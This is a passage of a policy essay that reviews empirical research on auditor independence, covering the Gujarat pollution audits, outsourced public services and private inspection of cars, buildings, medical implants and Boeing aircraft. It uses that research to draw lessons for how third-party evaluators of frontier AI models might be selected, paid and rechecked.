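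The share of readings that met the limits barely changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore keep polluting as before, even after an accurate report.

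The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false passes. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues defend the original figure because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples also showed very high pollution. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, although the estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

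### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. There are also good reasons to expect each to be less effective alone.

| Measure | Why it might fail alone | Separate evidence from Gujarat |
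|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An auditor may skip the measurements if the fee does not cover them | None |
| Higher fixed fee from a central fund | An auditor can keep the extra money and still take side payments from the plant | None in favour; extra income alone does not explain the result |
| Back-checks | Plants can still prefer an auditor known to be lenient | Tentative |
| Bonus for accuracy | Nobody can measure accuracy without back-checks | Suggestive, from its timing |

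Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often when the researchers had assigned them than when the plants had hired them. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Higher income does not explain the difference either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on any of its audits. A stricter comparison for these firms, which subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

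The bonus probably made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The comparison group had no similar jump. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed for that group then could also explain the jump.

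There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. When the colleges began rechecking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately on plants in that group, apparently because they realised that those reports might now be checked too.

### Why some auditors were accurate anyway

Even under the old system, some auditors told the truth. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Of these, 15 underreported pollution on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only 7. The worst firm understated pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were close to accurate.

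The more accurate audit firms seemed to earn more, even though most plants want a pass and accuracy should make it harder to find clients. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with a 12% higher audit fee, although a sample of 17 firms is too small to be sure. Plants with more accurate auditors also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, and the link remained after controlling for the pollution the board had previously found at each plant.

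The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired credible auditors so that the board would leave them alone. The head of the board said it knew the good auditors from the bad. Similarly, in Lizzeri's model of competing certifiers, the best sellers pay for a more informative certificate. In Gujarat, however, this demand for credibility supported only a small part of the market, and it depended on a regulator that could tell auditors apart and was willing to punish plants.

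Audit firms also sold environmental consulting, which many plants bought. In 2010, 44% of plants under the old system hired a consultant and paid an average of about 34,000 rupees, more than the average audit fee. An auditor that upset a client could therefore lose consulting work as well as the audit. Still, accurate auditors appeared to earn more from consulting too, so these data do not show that consulting made auditors lenient.

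### Extra inspections had less effect

During the same period, the researchers tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. The project hired recently retired board staff to visit randomly chosen plants, raising their average from about two inspections a year to four. In preliminary results published in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the extra visits led to more citations for violations. Pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers thought the extra inspections were a weak threat because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

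Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) emphasised a different reason in their final analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose. The board concentrated on plants it suspected, so half of all plants received less than one inspection a year while the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers estimated that an inspection targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They based this estimate on a model fitted to the experimental data, because the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of inspection.

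Random selection helped when it was used to assign auditors, because plants could no longer choose lenient ones. It did little in the other experiment, which used it to choose plants for inspection and so ignored what inspectors already knew about which ones were dirty. Back-checks could send most checkers where there is reason for suspicion and keep some visits random, so that no auditor can count on avoiding a check.

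### Laboratory experiments on selection and bias

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who hires the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, set up small experimental markets with managers, investors and auditors. Managers hired and fired the auditor in some markets, and investors did in others. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors chose them. This supports the idea that selection matters by itself, though the stakes were small and the games short. The investors also had a direct interest in accurate reports. Most people an AI system could harm have no comparable way to choose its evaluator.

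Researchers have also tested whether biased auditors know that they are biased. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, asked participants to estimate the value of a company while acting for either its buyer or its seller. Participants' estimates favoured the side they represented. The bias remained when the researchers asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, which suggests that participants believed their original estimates. Back-checks and penalties, which deter people who know they are lying, have less effect on people who sincerely misjudge the evidence.

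In Gujarat, the same firms reported differently depending on who hired them, and they left out measurements they knew they should take. That looks more like deliberate misreporting than unconscious bias. A pollution reading also leaves little room for sincere misjudgement. AI evaluators often have to judge how much a model's answers would help an attacker, or whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Unconscious bias is probably a larger problem in these judgements, and a bonus for accuracy is harder to design because there may be no agreed correct answer.

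### From the experiment to India's 2025 rules

After the experiment, Duflo and colleagues recommended that the Gujarat board assign auditors at random each year, hire outside experts to recheck their work, and fix how the auditors are paid. J-PAL, the research network through which the economists worked, reports that the board started requiring random assignment in 2015.

India's environment ministry extended the idea nationally with the Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025. The rules create a system of registered private auditors and provide for random assignment, but they do not specify who pays the auditor or how much. Random assignment also needs an agency to run it and enough registered auditors to draw from.

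How auditors are paid matters more once plants cannot choose them, because an assigned auditor could demand a high price for a favourable report. Duflo and colleagues point out that the fixed fee in Gujarat prevented this. If plants and their assigned auditors negotiate fees under the national rules, auditors may gain a way to extort plants. If competition or a low official rate keeps fees below the cost of taking measurements, auditors may go back to inventing the readings. The Gujarat results do not show how random assignment performs without central payment and back-checks.

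### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified to do much the same work. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. If only two organisations can properly test a model for biological risk, a random draw still gives the developer a 50% chance of getting the one it prefers. Both evaluators would also expect to work with the same few developers again, so they would still have a reason to keep those developers happy. An outside body could instead randomise smaller choices, such as which staff run a test, which tasks they use or when they begin.

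Annual assignment would also waste effort, because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, much as a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A longer assignment would make the developer's choice less important, provided the developer could not end it early.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluation because it has no equivalent of a standard chimney sample. A capability test's result depends partly on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model and which tools the evaluator gives it, so a second team that gets a more alarming result may be more skilled than the first rather than more honest. Many AI evaluations also have no numerical limit, so nobody can look for results bunched suspiciously just below one.

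AI models are in one respect easier to recheck than factories, because a developer can store an exact version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. If the developer did this and the evaluator recorded its prompts, settings and scoring rules, a second team could repeat the test under nearly the same conditions. This would expose invented scores and probably some selective reporting. It would not show whether the original test was too easy, so the second team would sometimes have to design its own.

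Back-checks are also a weaker threat because each evaluator completes so few evaluations. An evaluator that completes three a year, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has a 51% chance of avoiding back-checks that year. The rate would have to be about 54% to give a 90% chance of at least one. A back-checking scheme for AI evaluations would therefore need to check a much larger share of them than the Gujarat scheme did of its audits, although each back-check could be limited to part of an evaluation.

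Central payment is the easiest part of the reform to copy, and several proposals for AI include a pooled fund. But at the end of 2025, developers had influence over evaluators through control of their access as well as through money. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet about 30% of plants in the reformed group filed no report in each of 2009 and 2010, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them.

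The reports that arrived went to a regulator that could punish plants, and the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those it was likely to punish severely. An AI developer that can release a model regardless of what the evaluator finds is more like the plants slightly over the limit, which were audited more honestly but mostly kept polluting as before.

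## What contracted-out public services show about private provision

The Gujarat experiment compared private auditors under two sets of rules, so it could not show whether a government agency would have done the work better. Economists have studied what happens when governments pay private firms to run services instead of running them themselves, for services from refuse collection to prisons. The buyer of an audit has much the same problem as a state that hires a prison company, because a contract can easily set the price but not every aspect of quality.

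### Why a private owner may cut costs too far

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains when contracting out should work. In its model, a government that wants a service such as a prison can either employ a manager to run the prison or contract with a manager who owns it. Either way, the agreement sets a price and describes a basic service, but it cannot cover everything that may come up later.

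The manager can put effort into cutting costs in ways that also harm quality, such as replacing experienced guards with cheaper ones, or into improving quality. The agreement is too vague to forbid the first or require the second, and although the government can see what the manager has done, it could not prove this in court.

The owner decides anything the contract leaves open, so a private owner can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings. The owner has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and in the model they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for both cost cuts and improvements, and the government takes half the gain, or more if it could carry out part of the idea with a different manager. But the government also weighs the harm from a cost cut before agreeing to it, so the public manager has to consider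 that harm too.

The table gives an invented example, in which the government could get half the value of a public manager's ideas without that manager.

| Change | Gain to society, before the manager's effort | Private owner keeps | Public manager keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut that saves $1 and does $0.80 of harm to quality | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| A cut that saves $1 and does no harm | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
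| An improvement worth $1 after its costs | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |

Suppose each change takes $0.40 of effort. The private owner makes all three changes, and the harmful cut leaves society $0.20 worse off. The public manager makes none, so society misses a $0.60 gain from each of the two beneficial changes. Private ownership does better in this example, but it would do worse if most of the available changes were harmful cuts.

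In the model, private provision is better when cost cuts do little harm to quality, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak reasons to improve the service. Public provision is better when the harm from cuts nearly cancels the savings, and either improvements are unimportant or public employees have almost as much reason as private providers to make them. Private provision always costs less, but its quality can be higher or lower.

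Hart and colleagues concluded that private firms are suited to collecting refuse, because poorly qualified staff do little damage there, and to making weapons, because a government can test a weapon against precise requirements. They argued that maximum-security prisons should stay public, because no contract can define exactly when a guard may use force. American prison contracts relied on an accreditation scheme with 463 standards, but these typically required a prison to have written rules on a subject without specifying what the rules should be.

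### What the evidence shows overall

Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019), in *Outsourcing Public Services*, reviewed studies of seven services to see whether the theory holds. They ranked the services by contractibility, meaning how far a buyer can write the quality it wants into a contract and verify it:

1. The contract can specify quality and a court can cheaply enforce it, as with refuse collection.
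2. The contract can use only an imperfect measure of the provider's effort, such as the punctuality of buses.
3. Buyer and provider can both see the quality, but neither could prove it in court, as with the conduct of prison guards.
4. Only the provider knows the quality, as with some aspects of residential care for young people. Economists call this a credence good.

Outsourcing usually reduced costs. The results for cost and quality were mostly good where contracting was easy but mixed where it was hard, and in the hard cases the evidence on balance favoured public provision.

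The review excluded studies that did not deal credibly with selection, such as simple comparisons between cities that outsource and cities that do not, because the two groups may differ in other ways. It also warns that early studies may exaggerate the benefits of outsourcing, because they often covered the years when governments first opened a service to competition and the easiest savings were available.

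### Services with measurable results

Water supply in Argentina is one of the most encouraging cases. In the 1990s the country privatised local water companies covering about 30% of its municipalities. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) used differences in when and where this happened to estimate the effect on child mortality. The sample was 165,542 child deaths between 1990 and 1999, according to *Can privatization of the basic sanitation sector help combat child mortality?* (da Rosa Paula, 2020).

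Child mortality fell by 8% in the areas that privatised their water, and by 26% in the poorest. Privatisation was linked to fewer deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases but not to fewer deaths from causes unrelated to water, so better health care in general is an unlikely explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Water of Life* (2005), a blog post that quotes these results, notes that water is hard to privatise well in theory because it is a natural monopoly. Households could not discipline the companies by switching supplier. However, officials can test water and count the homes connected to the network, so water supply is near the contractible end of the scale.

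A randomised experiment in Liberia provides stronger evidence, though its results are less clear-cut. In 2016 the government handed the management of 93 randomly selected public schools to private operators. The schools stayed free and kept government teachers. *Outsourcing Education* (Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz, 2020) found that after one academic year, pupils in these schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and mathematics than pupils in comparison schools. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

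The operators received $50 per pupil on top of the $50 the government spent in comparison schools, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of private management from that of extra money. Results also differed considerably between operators, and some behaved in unforeseen and potentially harmful ways. The early gains levelled off. *Beyond Short-term Learning Gains* (Romero and Sandefur, 2019) estimates the effect on English at 0.16 standard deviations after three years, about the same as after one.

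Operators could have raised their schools' average scores by attracting stronger pupils or pushing out weaker ones. To rule this out, the researchers sampled pupils from enrolment lists that predated the programme (Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz 2018, *Outsourcing Service Delivery in a Fragile State*, an earlier version of the study). Removing a weak pupil would therefore not have improved an operator's measured result.

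### Paying for results

Paying for a result may not produce much extra effort, even when the buyer can measure that result. In 2007, France tested intensive counselling for people at risk of long-term unemployment in two programmes, one run by the public employment service and the other by private firms. Each adviser had at most 40 clients, compared with about 120 in the standard service, and met them weekly instead of monthly. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) analysed 43,977 job seekers whom local offices had randomly assigned to one of the two programmes or to the standard service.

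The public programme raised participants' chance of leaving unemployment for a job within six months by 10.2 percentage points, from a base of about 21%. The private programme raised it by 4.5 points, though the difference between the two is only weakly statistically significant. The private programme was also far more expensive. Firms could earn €3,000 to €3,947 per person, depending on the region, while the public programme cost roughly €657. The public programme also shortened the time participants spent on unemployment benefit by 18 days over a year, while the private programme did not shorten it.

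The firms received 30% of the maximum fee when someone enrolled, another 35% if that person found a job within six months, and the remaining 35% if the job lasted six months. With a maximum fee of €3,600, a firm would receive €1,080 for enrolling someone and another €2,520 if that person found a lasting job. About 18% of the private programme's participants would have found a qualifying job without counselling, and counselling raised this by 5 percentage points. If all these jobs lasted six months, the firm would receive an average of €1,080 per participant for enrolment, about €464 for jobs participants would have found anyway, and only €126 for the additional jobs due to counselling.

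These incentives may explain why the firms enrolled 43% of the job seekers assigned to them while the public service enrolled 32%. Behaghel and colleagues found no sign of cream-skimming (accepting only people who are easy to place). But the private programme did less for the most employable participants, which suggests that firms may have enrolled them but left them to find work on their own (parking). The gap between the programmes was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, for the lasting jobs that earned the full fee.

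The incentives may not be the whole explanation. Some firms seem to have been less skilled at counselling, and the market for it was new in France. The public advisers had applied to join the programme and were unusually motivated, so the result may overstate how well public provision works in general. Still, Behaghel and colleagues cite a Swedish trial that found no difference between private and public programmes, and a German one in which the public programme did better.

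A typical private prison contract pays a daily rate for each occupied bed, so the company loses money when a prisoner leaves and isn't replaced. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) compared prisoners in Mississippi using staggered changes in prison capacity. Those in private prisons served about 90 extra days, which cancelled half of the savings contracting offered the state.

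The delay in release was linked to conduct violations, which are breaches of prison rules that staff record. A 2016 version of Mukherjee's *Does Prison Privatization Distort Justice?* reported that prisoners in private prisons were 15% more likely to receive a violation than those in public prisons, and received twice as many. Staff may have recorded more violations to keep beds full, or private prisons may have been more disorderly. Either way, the company's income depended partly on records kept by its own staff. The extra time in prison did not appear to reduce reoffending.

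### Monitoring and replacing the provider

A detailed contract is of little use if the buyer does not enforce it. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that the company ESMOR ran for the US Immigration and Naturalization Service. ESMOR won the contract with a low bid based on low wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed, but it broke the contract by not giving them the required training.

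The immigration service had officials on site at the detention centre that ESMOR ran under contract. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them, and encouraged the service to reassign an officer who complained about the centre. A few months later, in June 1995, detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The service's own report showed that the service had not done all it could to enforce the contract. Evaluators embedded at AI developers could end up in the same position as that officer if nobody with the power to act responds to what they find.

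The buyer also needs a realistic alternative to the current provider. It can switch easily when several similar firms want the work, but not when only one firm has the facilities. Andersson and colleagues list this among the reasons governments often keep some of the work in-house. A government that still provides part of a service can take over if a contractor fails, and its staff know enough about the work to write a better contract. An in-house team is also unlikely to join private bidders in fixing prices.

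### What changes when the inspected company is the buyer

In all of these services, the government paid and wanted good quality, even when it did not get it. Users could often notice failures. In an auditee-pays market, the inspected company will often prefer a less thorough audit, and most of the harm from a false pass falls on people outside the contract.

Both parts of the case for private provision in Hart and colleagues' model are weaker when companies hire their own auditors. An auditor that saves money by looking less carefully keeps the savings, and its client has little reason to object. Because the auditor also has to sell its improvements to that client, it has good reason to become faster and more discreet, but not to get better at finding faults. The exception is a client that needs others to believe the report, like the relatively clean factories in Gujarat that seemed willing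 to pay more for accurate auditors.

Customer choice can make audits worse, although it often improves other services. Hart and colleagues thought the case for private schools was strong where parents could choose among them, because parents can judge a school and move their children. They were less confident about hospitals, since patients often cannot tell whether they received proper care. They thought letting prisoners choose their prison was probably a bad idea, because companies would compete for them by tolerating drugs and gangs, and perhaps by making escape easy. An AI developer choosing its safety evaluator is more like the prisoner than the parent, because it too may prefer a lenient provider.

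The threat of losing a contract gives a school operator hired by the state a reason to teach well, but it gives an evaluator hired by a developer a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat reforms removed this threat for auditors, among other changes, and false passes fell sharply. Government-licensed private inspectors, such as garages that test cars, face the same pressure to be lenient if customers can choose their inspector.

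The lessons about contractibility apply whoever the buyer is. A contract for an AI evaluation can require the evaluator to run named tests, spend a minimum number of days on them and keep complete logs, all of which the buyer can verify. The buyer can measure the evaluator's skill only imperfectly, for example by planting a known fault in a model to see whether the evaluator finds it. An expert who watched the evaluation may see clearly whether the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability, but have difficulty proving it to anyone else. A judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate is close to a credence good, because outsiders may have no way to assess it.

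Strong financial incentives are riskier for the parts of this work that are harder to specify in a contract. Andersson and colleagues point out that rewarding what a buyer can measure draws effort away from what the buyer can't measure. An evaluator paid for each completed report could profit by accepting many models and testing only superficially those it expected to pass, much as the French firms may have neglected their most employable clients. An evaluator paid by the day could profit from recommending further tests, as a Mississippi prison company profited when its staff recorded violations. Fixed payment avoids some of these problems but leaves the evaluator free to do the minimum, so it works best with back-checks or with staff who care about the result for its own sake. Andersson and colleagues cite evidence that such staff are more common in the public and non-profit sectors.

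Even if a government paid for every evaluation, the theory would not clearly favour public or private evaluators. Cutting corners could do serious harm, which favours a public institute. But AI testing methods are immature and need rapid improvement, which favours private organisations that can profit from better ones. Hart and colleagues found the same tension in schools and hospitals. They thought competition resolved it for schools. Letting developers choose their evaluators cannot do the same for AI.

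The best compromise is probably for a capable public body to buy evaluations from outside organisations and do some of the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute probably has enough technical staff to judge many evaluators' methods and repeat some of their tests. A regulator without such staff would have to trust the evaluators it hired, and would struggle to replace them if they did poor work.

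## Private inspectors who act for the state: vehicles, buildings, medical devices and aircraft

Governments often require an inspection but let the people being inspected choose and pay a private inspector. Most American states that test car emissions do this. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites for *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* and found that 27 states license competing private firms, 11 run their own test stations, one does both, and one licenses a private monopoly.

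Millions of cars go through the same test, so researchers can estimate how often inspectors pass cars that should fail and what makes inspectors more lenient. Serious failures of buildings, medical devices and aircraft are much rarer, and most of the evidence about their inspectors comes from official inquiries and court cases. An inquiry can establish what an inspector knew and how a dangerous product passed inspection. But inquiries start from a disaster, so they cannot show how often private inspectors fail or whether public inspectors would have done better.

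### Detecting leniency in emissions tests

A garage that falsifies a test leaves no record of the car's true emissions, so researchers must infer leniency from patterns in the results. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) studied California, where state officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside and did not penalize drivers whose cars failed. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) reports that private inspectors cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%, after adjusting for differences between the cars.

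Part of that gap could arise because owners can have their cars tuned before a test but not before a random roadside check. However, the gap disappeared for newer cars that dealers inspected while a warranty covered emissions repairs. Those owners had little to lose from a failed test, so leniency is the more likely explanation for the gap among other cars.

A garage could also make money by failing cars and then repairing them, but losing customers mattered more. Among owners who had a car inspected at any of 29 neighbouring firms in Fresno in both 1990 and 1992, 72% of those whose car passed in 1990 went back to the same firm, compared with 56% of those whose car failed. Both figures overstate the return rate because they leave out owners who went outside the group in 1992. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm about $47 a month in inspection profits.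 Chain stores and firms with many inspectors were stricter, probably because each inspector gained less from keeping a customer.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition made vehicle inspectors more lenient, using 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. With each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a station's pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each additional competitor was associated with a pass for about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

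Busy areas might have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that only competition for customers would produce:

- Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours at 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose.
- Nearby competitors had an effect on cars from model year 2000 or earlier but almost none on newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer memory, and the rules made this trick easier with the older cars.
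- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- New stations, which had to win customers from established rivals, responded to competition more strongly.

These comparisons are good evidence that competition caused some leniency. They do not measure the total amount, because a station with no close neighbour may be lenient too. New York's fixed price did not prevent leniency, because drivers still chose the station and stations competed on service, including the likelihood of a pass. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors received a fixed fee and the researchers assigned them to factories.

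The cheating left clearer traces in Mexico City. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, a draft of a study published in 2015, used records from 2003 covering 1.6 million vehicles and 80 test centres. Computers recorded the emissions directly, so technicians could not type in false readings. For a bribe, a technician could instead test a clean "donor" car and enter the dirty car's details. The same donor car often supplied readings for several vehicles in a row, which produced nearly identical results for cars of different ages and engine sizes.

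Oliva tested whether consecutive readings at each centre resembled one another more than the cars and testing equipment could explain. She found evidence of cheating at 63 of the 80 centres. If all 80 were honest, her threshold would flag about four by chance. She then used the number of cars that passed unexpectedly to estimate that owners of at least 9.6% of older cars had paid a bribe, typically about $20. This estimate is less certain than the number of suspicious centres because it depends on a model of how owners decide whether to cheat, retake the test or risk a fine. In 2002, undercover reporters had visited seven centres and found that six would pass a polluting car for a tip.

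### What happened when a second station opened

The effect in New York is small, perhaps because most stations there already had rivals. Chile offers a better test because the government decides how many firms may operate in each town, and about half of the markets outside Santiago have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when the government let in another firm. Pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points for the whole inspection and about 5 points for emissions. About 90% of cars had passed the emissions test before, so the share failing it fell by about half.

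The effect was strongest in markets that previously had only one station. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new station opened, which suggests that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes.

Chilean inspection stations are not allowed to repair cars, sell parts or advertise, and no station has ever charged less than its maximum price. They send their results to the government electronically, and state inspectors visit every week without warning. A station that cheats can lose its licence. Even so, giving drivers a choice of station was apparently enough to make inspections more lenient. Two stations share the same pool of cars and risk their licences by cheating, so both would be better off if neither cheated. But each has reason to fear that the other will be lenient first.

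Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend that firms compete for a temporary monopoly in each town. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already use single operators. If a government wants several firms, it could assign each driver to a station and charge a fee for switching. In the paper's model, a station without rivals has no reason to cheat, but the model leaves out bribes like those in Mexico City. The abstract of a later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), still presents monopoly as effective, but no longer as the only solution.

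The study also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a new station opened. That estimate is less reliable than the pass rates, because the government usually licensed new stations where the number of cars was growing, and more traffic also causes pollution. The researchers found no effect on road accidents.

### Building control in England

Local councils used to check whether building work in England met the regulations. The Building Act 1984 allowed developers to hire a private "approved inspector" instead, and councils then had to compete with private firms for the fees.

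In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread through combustible cladding added during a refurbishment and killed 72 people. Kensington and Chelsea council's building control department, not a private inspector, had approved the refurbishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the department had failed in its duty to make sure the design met the regulations and bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous state.

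The inquiry nevertheless concluded that commercial interests had damaged building control as a whole. Private inspectors wanted to win and keep customers, which conflicted with their duty to the public, and competition had given councils a similar conflict. The inquiry also criticised the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building control, for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

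Dame Judith Hackitt, who led a government review after the fire, had already recommended in 2018 that developers of high-rise housing should not choose their own inspector. The Building Safety Act 2022 made this change. Since October 2023, a public Building Safety Regulator has handled building control for new residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Individual inspectors must now register and show that they are competent. The Act left developers of lower buildings free to choose between a council and a private firm.

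The inquiry recommended that the government go further and appoint an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do this work. The government accepted and appointed a panel under Hackitt in 2025. Meanwhile, the new regulator struggled with its workload. It was supposed to decide on designs for new high-rise buildings within 12 weeks, but many decisions took several times as long, which delayed construction of new homes.

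### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device must hire a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has approved to check such products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and surgeons around the world implanted them in hundreds of thousands of women.

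TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures for making implants consistently and safely. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the purchasing records, which could have shown how much approved gel the company was buying. The French medical regulator uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

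Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to investigate if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim later that year, but French appeal courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in 2021.

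TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and the case does not show that TÜV Rheinland knowingly gave a false pass to keep a client. But the rules required so little that an auditor could follow them and review a manufacturer's procedures for ten years without discovering what was in the product.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Officials from the European Commission and several countries now help vet the notified bodies themselves. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. However, they must tell it if another one has refused their application or if they withdrew an application before a decision, which makes auditor shopping harder.

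The stricter system soon had a backlog. The European Commission reported that by October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new rules but issued about 2,000 certificates. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because hospitals might otherwise have run short of equipment.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit that checked on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met safety requirements. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the unit's roughly 1,500 members. These inspectors were less independent than a private inspection firm because they were reviewing their own employer's work.

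Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA and foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not learn of the change.

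An investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Delegation was therefore not the only problem, since a government inspector who relied on Boeing's disclosures could have been misled too.

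Congress changed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now must approve each member of the unit and provide advisers whom members can contact directly. Managers who interfere with members' work can be penalized. The FAA may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

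The Act left the members on Boeing's payroll. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence members' pay and risk of layoff. In 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

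### The case for private inspection

Governments turn to private inspectors largely because there is so much to inspect. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine high-risk inspection systems, mostly in the United States, to draw lessons for AI. It argues that private auditors can expand more quickly than public bodies and often already have specialised skills. The delays at England's Building Safety Regulator fit this argument, although the backlog for European medical devices shows that private inspectors can run short of capacity too. As for skills, Boeing's engineers understood their aircraft in more detail than the FAA's small office could.

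Even lenient inspections can be worthwhile. Barahona and colleagues estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with a single station in each market, but that they would be 56% higher without inspections. The existing system therefore achieves about 44% of the reduction they expect from single stations. Outside Santiago, where many towns already have only one station, it achieves about 62%. These rough calculations put the benefits at 3.6 times the costs in Santiago and 2.6 times elsewhere.

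Stricter inspection can also cost more than it saves. Oliva estimated that ending bribery in Mexico City and making repeat tests more expensive would prevent deaths valued at $1.5 million but cost car owners $3.7 million. The balance would probably differ for a building or an aircraft, where one false pass can kill many people.

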